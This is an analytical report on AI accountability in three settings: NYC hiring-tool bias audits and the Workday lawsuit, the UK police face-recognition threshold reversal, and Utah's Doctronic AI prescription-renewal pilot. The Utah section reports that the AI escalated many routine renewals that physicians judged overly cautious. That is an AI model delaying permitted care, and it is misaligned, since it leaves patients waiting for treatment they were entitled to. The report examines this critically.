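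The authors argue that a ratio is unreliable unless the auditor knows how the company produced it. In their example, a hiring tool lists candidates over several pages. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, a selection rate that ignores page order will miss the disparity that matters. The argument is sound, although BABL AI sells these audits and gains from defining them more broadly.

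In BABL AI's approach, the audited company runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence. Lam and colleagues think this keeps auditors from judging their own work, though they concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. An employer can still choose a firm that only computes the ratios.

Staff at another audit firm, Eticas, built software to automate the city's calculations. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the problems they still met.

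### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among the same companies.

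The department depended on complaints, and it received only two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The low number is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know that software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI, which performs bias audits, told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. That enforcement should lead to more published ratios, but the law would still set no minimum acceptable ratio.

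### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing hiring software by a different standard. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants through Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, and that every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. Those laws cover employers, employment agencies and their agents, so he first had to establish that a software vendor could count as one of these.

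In July 2024 the federal court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent if they had handed part of the hiring decision to its tools, as Mobley alleged. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age. The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage and cited its guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The federal retreat from disparate impact has not ended the case, because private plaintiffs can sue without the agency's help.

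In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) states that they must prove a specific practice caused a significant disparate impact on a protected group.

An impact ratio can help show the disparity, but not its cause. If employers demand recent degrees, older applicants will do worse regardless of what Workday's AI adds. The court's test also has no fixed number like 0.80, and Workday can raise defences even if the applicants prove all three points. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might therefore withstand a legal challenge. The city's calculation also leaves out age, so a tool with excellent ratios for race and sex might still be unlawful because of its effect on older people.

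Even the size of the disparity depends on how a recommendation is defined. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates the fit between an applicant and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court asked the parties to negotiate which ratings count as a recommendation. Suppose 40 per cent of younger applicants are rated strong and 20 per cent good, while 30 per cent of older applicants are rated strong and 30 per cent good. If only "strong" counts, the ratio of the older group's recommendation rate to the younger group's is 0.75. If "good" counts too, it is 1.00.

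Mobley's side has struggled to get evidence. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that in 2026 the court declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that Workday neither controlled nor possessed it. Workday can also keep secret the results of its own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, the disputed tool. The court held that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

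The court nevertheless refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" at a hearing, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject a wider class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that employers made the decisions. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age,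 because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. That is a serious gap in an age discrimination case, though the rulings on customer data probably contributed to it.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less persuasive because most applications fail at both kinds of employer. The useful comparison is between the success rates of older and younger applicants at each kind. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

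### The case for a fixed ratio

After three years of litigation, Mobley's lawyers still lack the kind of figures on age that Local Law 144 requires employers to post on their websites for race and sex. If the city's calculation had included age, applicants could have seen whether there was a disparity without going to court. A fixed measure also stops a vendor from choosing whichever metric makes its product look best. Employers know in advance what to collect and can calculate the ratio at once instead of waiting a year or two to see who performs well. Outsiders can also check the work. Gerchick and colleagues could recognise a ratio above 1.00 as a departure from the rules only because the rules define the formula.

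The drawback of a legal minimum is that people can easily do no more than it requires. Almost every audit the researchers collected covered only the groups the city requires. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but an impact ratio cannot establish that.

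Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and it also requires employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban targets discrimination directly, but someone still has to prove it, and *Mobley* shows how hard that is without data.

New York could fix many of the faults while keeping its ratio. It could collect the audits in one place, extend them to age and disability, and require figures at the threshold each employer actually uses. Setting a pass mark would be more contentious. If an employer adjusted its tool to lift one racial group's ratio above 0.80, it might face the objection mortgage lenders have raised in New Jersey, that the rule pushes them into choices based on race.

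## Police face recognition in Britain: testers find bias and police chiefs set the threshold

In September 2024 Britain's police chiefs learned that the software their forces used to identify suspects from photographs produced more false matches for women, black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered forces to raise the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach before the software reports a possible match, and this removed much of the bias. The chiefs reversed the order the next month after forces complained of having fewer leads. They had no pass mark to meet, like employers in New York, who can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using their hiring software. The chiefs also controlled the threshold, which determined how large the bias was.

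### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test results from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Forces search these images about 25,000 times a month. Parliament's research office, POST, gives a figure of over 16.5 million facial records in the database.

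A search starts with a probe image, such as a frame from a security camera, of someone the police want to identify. Software from the company Cognitec scores each custody image by how closely the face resembles the probe. It lists the highest-scoring images and leaves out any below the threshold. A trained operator compares the listed faces with the probe and passes a likely match to the investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting on it.

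If the suspect's photograph is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and police may investigate people only because they resemble the suspect. Raising the threshold reduces these false matches, but the software also misses more suspects whose photographs are in the database.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, which describes its method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and film extras or from the police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The test database contained about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women.

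In 3,513 searches the database also contained a portrait of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 the database had no portrait of the volunteer, so any face the software returned was a mistake. The testers knew who was in each volunteer's photograph, so they could be as sure of the correct answer as a laboratory that mixes its own DNA samples.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns a list of strangers whenever the right person is absent, so NPL measured both missed matches and false matches at five thresholds. The table uses NPL's false positive rates to show how many of every 10,000 searches with no true match would return at least one wrong face.

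| Threshold | Suspects found if in the database | False matches per 10,000: white | False matches per 10,000: Asian | False matches per 10,000: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4 | 400 | 550 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 |

The press reported rates of 5.5 per cent for black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. These figures are correct but apply only at a threshold of 0.80. NPL analysed that threshold because the differences between groups were clearly visible there. Black women fared worst, with a rate of 9.9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for black men and 0.1 per cent for white women.

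The exact ratios between groups are uncertain. The standard error for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had accounted for all the false matches in that group. Still, the gap between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

Police searches are harder than those in NPL's test. The test's probe images were mostly sharp and well framed, while police often have only a poor still from a security camera. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so there are many more chances to find a stranger who looks like the suspect. Many custody images are also poor. In Scotland, the biometrics commissioner and the police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of those taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images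 hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

### What NPL counted as fair

NPL chose the definition of fairness as well as the metrics. It called a system equitable if results did not vary between groups, or if the variation was not statistically significant or made no practical difference to the people concerned.

Statistical significance is a poor pass mark because it depends on the size of the test. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL considered the differences in false positive rates too small to be significant. Yet if the measured rates are right, 10,000 searches for suspects who are not in the database would produce 60 false matches if the suspects were black and none if they were white. Upstart's monitor had a similar problem when it used a standard error to decide how much loss of accuracy a lender could accept.

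NPL and Cambridge researchers both studied the software that Essex Police use to scan crowds, and both found that it was best at recognising black men. The Cambridge team found the difference statistically significant but NPL did not, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026).

NPL pointed out that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does. In its example, which used a threshold of 0.70, black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false matches when the probe images came equally from all six groups. Their share fell to 9 per cent when NPL weighted the images to match arrest figures, but they accounted for only about 1 per cent of those arrests. White men accounted for 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false matches.

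### Who gains from a higher threshold

Suppose the police search for 10,000 black suspects and 10,000 white suspects, half of each group are in the database, and the photographs are as good as NPL's. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would then have these effects:

| | Black suspects | White suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches lost | 120 | 90 |
| False matches prevented | 245 | 2 |

White people made up more than 80 per cent of the arrests in NPL's figures, so a typical force would notice the lost leads but see little benefit. Most of the benefit would go to black and Asian people in the database, whom the police would no longer have a reason to investigate.

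At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test, but it began to miss people from some groups more often than others. It found 98 per cent of Asian subjects, 91 per cent of white subjects and 87 per cent of black subjects. As with COMPAS, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which NPL could not measure.

### The reversal

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used police documents to describe how police chiefs responded to NPL's early findings. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered the higher threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. According to its documents, the change significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent, or from 14,000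 to 3,500 a month if forces ran 25,000 searches. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now had limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

These figures count possible matches, right or wrong, so they do not show how many useful leads the forces lost. In NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. The much steeper fall in real searches has two likely explanations. Many of the missing results may have been false matches, in which case the police lost little. Or real probe images may score so much lower than NPL's that the new threshold also removed many correct matches, which would make the forces' complaint serious. To find out, the police would have had to trace what happened to a sample of the earlier results.

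The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software finds over 99 per cent of suspects at the police's "operational setting". In NPL's test it found 99 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85. The police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are wide. The summary nevertheless describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

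### Does human review solve the problem?

The Home Office argues that the bias does not determine what happens to anyone, because people check every result. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and both a trained operator and an investigating officer must look at it. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search, according to the council's documents.

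NPL did not test human review, so its report doesn't show how many false matches operators catch. Catching them is difficult because the software selects strangers who look like the suspect. Review may also leave the inequality in place. If operators rejected 90 per cent of false matches in every group, the 550 for black suspects at a threshold of 0.80 would fall to 55 and the 4 for white suspects to fewer than 1, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

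Some evidence on human checks comes from the Met's live face recognition, which uses different software to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The AI Incident Database carries a news report on ten false alerts from 3.1 million images. Eight involved people who were black or from another ethnic minority. Officers dismissed four alerts before approaching anyone, but in the other six they approached the wrong person. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and an officer in the street has less time to check a match than an operator at a desk.

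The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces run searches after a crime. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, sets out the inspectors' findings from November 2026. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied on a match without enough further checks. They did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

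These findings weaken the Home Office's defence considerably. Without full records, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is not very reassuring. Police may also have questioned people because of a false match, and nobody knows how many. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing for the local officials who oversee police forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

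### Who did not know

The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, Wilding and Boffey report. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, ministers learned of NPL's draft findings in October 2024, the month of the reversal, and the final report arrived in April 2025. The government published the results on 4 December 2025, fifteen months after the police chiefs first heard about them.

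The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO could have questioned the reversal in 2024 if it had known about it.

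A second watchdog, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was in an even weaker position. William Webster took up the post in November 2025, after the biometrics part of the job had been vacant for almost a year. He responded to the news by calling for timely publication of research and prompt warnings to regulators about possible bias.

The ICO has since audited several forces. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes good practice and some weaknesses at Essex and Leicestershire Police. In August 2026 the ICO reported mixed findings across the forces it examined, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

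### Bridges and the equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to face recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), in which Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged his local force's use of live face recognition. The court ruled in his favour, partly because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The developer kept its training data secret, and the court held that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on the developer. The court also found that having an officer check each match was not enough, because people misidentify faces too.

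The court did not find that the software was biased. The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, so a force can breach it even with fair software, or comply with biased software if it has investigated the bias and properly weighed it. Like the Supreme Court of Canada in *Ewert*, the court required the deployer to look for evidence but chose no metric or maximum gap.

The Met and South Wales Police later had NPL test their own software, from NEC. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* explains that NPL found in 2023 that the software could run at settings with no statistically significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at lower thresholds, false positives fell disproportionately on black people. So before the police reversed the change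 to the national system's threshold, they had evidence from another system that the threshold affects racial bias.

The NPL test of the national database is the kind of inquiry *Bridges* calls for. It is less clear that the police chiefs gave due regard to the results. Their documents mention both the bias and the harm to investigations, which is some evidence that they weighed the two. But they would need more than human review to justify the outcome. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and unlikely to succeed in court.

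A claim of indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, would be harder for the police to defend against. They would have to show that the lower threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and for that they would need to know how many of the recovered leads were correct.

### The Thompson case

In 2024 the Met's live cameras mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, for his brother, who was on a police watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Thompson says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Error rates measured mostly on strangers understate this risk because close relatives tend to look alike.

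Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy on live face recognition, arguing that it gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) dates the judgment to 21 April 2026. The court disagreed and held that the policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

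The judges called the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The ruling therefore has little bearing on how accurate face recognition must be. A policy can state clearly where cameras may go even if the software makes too many mistakes. Page (2026) also argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions open. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

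### A new algorithm and a promised law

The Home Office plans to remedy the biased software with a new algorithm from Idemia. In NPL's test, it found every suspect and produced no false matches for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is a big improvement, but National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same set of volunteers' photographs as the Cognitec test. If it also ran about 3,900 searches with no true match, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 false matches in 10,000 searches, and it could be higher with a larger database.

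Cognitec says its own newer versions are also much less biased. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The Home Office had planned to test the Idemia algorithm in early 2026 and now expects forces to start adopting it in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

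Adopting Idemia's algorithm will not change who controls the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the initial settings will be based on NPL's results and other evidence, but it leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy".

The government also plans to replace the patchwork of rules, while the EU already covers biometric systems in its AI Act. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promised a new watchdog and compulsory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over the work of existing oversight roles and enforce standards.

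The watchdog may have less say over standards. In its December 2025 consultation paper, the government suggested that the watchdog could set standards of scientific validity. Under the November plan, the watchdog will advise on standards, and the government will consult it when writing a binding code of practice.

The police already had an independent test that had found the bias before the reversal in 2024, so compulsory testing alone would not have prevented it. A law could have prevented it only by limiting the gap between groups or giving someone outside the police control of the threshold. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each technology. The government intends to legislate through its Police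 Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament at the time.

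## AI prescription renewals in Utah: the medical board against the state AI office

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. A state office that specialises in AI approved the trial, and the state's medical licensing board learned of it only after the launch. In Britain, nobody outside the police could stop police chiefs from lowering the face recognition threshold. Utah's board was an outside body with medical expertise, but state officials told it that its role was advisory.

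### A waiver instead of a licence

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature passed SB 149, which created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it relax rules for companies that want to test AI. The office does this through regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time. In return, the company follows a safety plan and sends the office data, which the state can use when considering permanent changes to the law. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

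Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the text the parties signed in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against the clinicians named on the renewals for unprofessional conduct. Patients keep their right to sue. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, a far stronger sanction than Upstart's monitor had.

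Doctronic, the developer, proposed the safety plan attached to the agreement, including the criteria in it. But the state says it had medical professionals review the plan and adopted many of their changes.

### How a renewal works

The patient proves their identity online and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician who works for Doctronic. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

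The AI may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs on an agreed list. The list includes vitamins and allergy pills, but also antidepressants, heart drugs and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. The AI may not change a dose or start a new treatment.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
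- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks every renewal after the AI has issued it.
- From then on, physicians check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

In its proposal, Doctronic promises "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care and names the metrics for judging it. In phase one, these are how often the AI approves eligible requests, how often it agrees with the reviewing physicians, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Later phases add patient satisfaction, the time a renewal takes, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human physician.

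The proposal calls these metrics benchmarks but sets no figure for any of them. It is also unclear whether the approval rate measures safety, since a high rate could mean that most requests are routine or that the AI overlooks problems. The move to the next phase depends on the number of patients, not on results. State officials later wrote that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but they gave no figure either.

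A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, does have pass marks. Legion's AI renews only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. It must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second.

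Outsiders can check a company's results against these figures, and a company that misses them cannot easily claim success. But a concordance rate counts every disagreement equally, so a disagreement over an overdue blood test would use up one of the 4 allowed disagreements, just as one over a dangerous drug interaction would.

### The letters of April 2026

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Zach Boyd, director of the AI office, and Mark Steinagel, head of the licensing division, replied the next day. The table compares the letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) with the reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026).

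| | Medical board | State officials |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of a renewal | Each one needs a fresh clinical judgement | The AI's assessment mirrors a physician's |
| Medical review before launch | The state did not consult the board | Several medical professionals reviewed the plan |
| Safety | Patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years | Physicians review every renewal, so the pilot meets the standard of care |
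| Authority | Medical professionals must review all proposals before launch | The 2024 law puts the AI office in charge, and the board advises |
| Next step | Suspend the pilot | Continue it and review the data together |

The officials also suggested in a footnote that the members had sidestepped Utah's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

The state's claim to meet the standard of care, the level of care expected of a competent professional, is reasonable for phase one, when a physician approves every renewal. It does not justify phase three, when at least 90 per cent of renewals would go unchecked. The board described how renewals ought to happen, but the AI office later pointed out that many physicians approve refill requests in batches without looking closely at each patient.

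The exchange fits Abbott's theory that professions compete for work by defining the problem. In its proposal, Doctronic called refills "repetitive administrative tasks", which a company can automate like other paperwork. The board called them clinical decisions, which would make them the medical profession's work. The officials invited the board to examine concordance rates and escalation figures with them. That would let the board interpret the results, but Doctronic had already chosen the metrics.

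According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the medical board's chair, speaking only for himself, summed up the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it". A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme, according to the same report. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that the AI office was not a medical licensing authority and should defer to the medical board on patient safety.

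Most of the board's members belong to the profession whose work the AI might take over, which is a reason not to defer to the board fully. But the state's way of getting medical advice was also flawed, because the state could choose which physicians to ask and which of their suggestions to ignore.

### A clinical question for the AI office

Two weeks after the letters, in a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require that Doctronic's AI have the patient's medical record. Physicians would normally regard that question as theirs to decide. The AI has access to a list of the drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it may not have the test results, diagnoses and hospital notes in the medical record.

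Under the strictest option, the AI could renew a prescription only if Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The office chose a milder option, in which Doctronic recommends both and notes the reason if the patient declines. It also rejected a third option of changing nothing.

The office argued that clinicians in ordinary practice often work without a full record. Emergency physicians see patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can provide a 30-day supply of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The office also worried about access to care, citing an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It thought the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a record would matter most.

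The comparison with emergency care is weak, as the office partly conceded. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a record is most useful in long-term treatment. The access argument is weaker than the 22.1 per cent suggests, because the strict option would have let people without a regular provider take the free appointment instead. The office's claim that the drug list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring is also doubtful, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin and the memorandum itself names a kidney test as relevant to metformin.

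The office then set rules for particular drugs. It proposed taking flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off the list. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, and Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids on its own. The office developed these rules with clinical experts after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list, so the medical board's members did influence the criteria, but only by complaining after the launch.

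The memorandum also covered liability for the AI's mistakes. In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had criticised the contract in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) as unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

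### The first results

In May the state published results from the pilot's first months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. The AI escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician, and reviewers considered 31 per cent of those escalations overly cautious. The sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

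| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case and usually accepted the renewal. Counting a renewal as correct if either physician accepted it raises the agreement rate from 91 to 97 per cent and cuts doubtful renewals from 65 to 22.

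This rule can only raise the AI's score, because no second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. Suppose second physicians had reviewed those too and wanted more information in 9 per cent of them. If a renewal needed both physicians' approval to count as correct, 124 of the 720 would be in doubt.

| Reference answer | Doubtful renewals | Overly cautious escalations | Agreement on all 1,000 requests | False positive rate |
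|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either physician accepts | 22 | 87 | 89% | 10% |
| First physician accepts | 65 | 87 | 85% | 25% |
| Both physicians accept (hypothetical) | 124 | 87 | 79% | 39% |

The first physician judged that 258 requests were not ready for renewal, and the AI recommended renewing 65 of them, a false positive rate of 25 per cent. This sounds much worse than the 91 per cent agreement rate for the same decisions. But it may be too harsh a measure, since a physician who asks for a laboratory result has not refused the renewal and might approve it a day later.

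Easy cases also raise the agreement rate. If physicians would have renewed every prescription that they said the AI was overly cautious to escalate, a program that approved all 1,000 requests would have agreed with the first reviewers 74 per cent of the time. The AI agreed with them 85 per cent of the time, only 11 percentage points more.

Doctronic would have failed phase one under Legion's criterion, because its results of 91 and 97 per cent are both below 98. They are also below the figure the state quoted at the launch. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the AI's prescription recommendations had matched physicians' in more than 99 per cent of cases. Doctronic's proposal cites a similar figure, 99.2 per cent, from a study of 500 urgent care visits co-written by the company's two founders. In that study the AI's treatment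 plans nearly always matched the clinicians', although its first-choice diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent of cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs, so the lower renewal results don't mean the AI got worse, but they do show why a company's result in one setting is a poor substitute for testing in another.

### Who judged the AI

The physicians who supplied the reference answers worked for Doctronic. They may have been honest, but they had reason to want the pilot to succeed. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not know of it either, and any mistake they shared as a result would count as agreement.

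Doctronic also rated the seriousness of the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate". About three months into the pilot, the office stated on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office has since begun an independent evaluation, which should reduce the conflict of interest.

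In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah's AI office reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which no physician would achieve either. But two physicians who work for the same company and read the same AI-written history may well agree for reasons that have little to do with the patient.

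Doctronic can also change the system between phases. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians had found many of the escalations overly cautious. This would move a threshold, as the British police did with face recognition. Fewer patients would wait for a physician who then approves the renewal anyway, but the AI would probably also approve more requests that needed a closer look. The phase one results would no longer describe the system in use. The office, by contrast, called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

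### Does agreement show safety?

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, argued in a 25 June letter to the medical board that concordance rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to act independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A reviewer who starts from the AI's recommendation may agree with it partly because of this bias, which would inflate the concordance rate.

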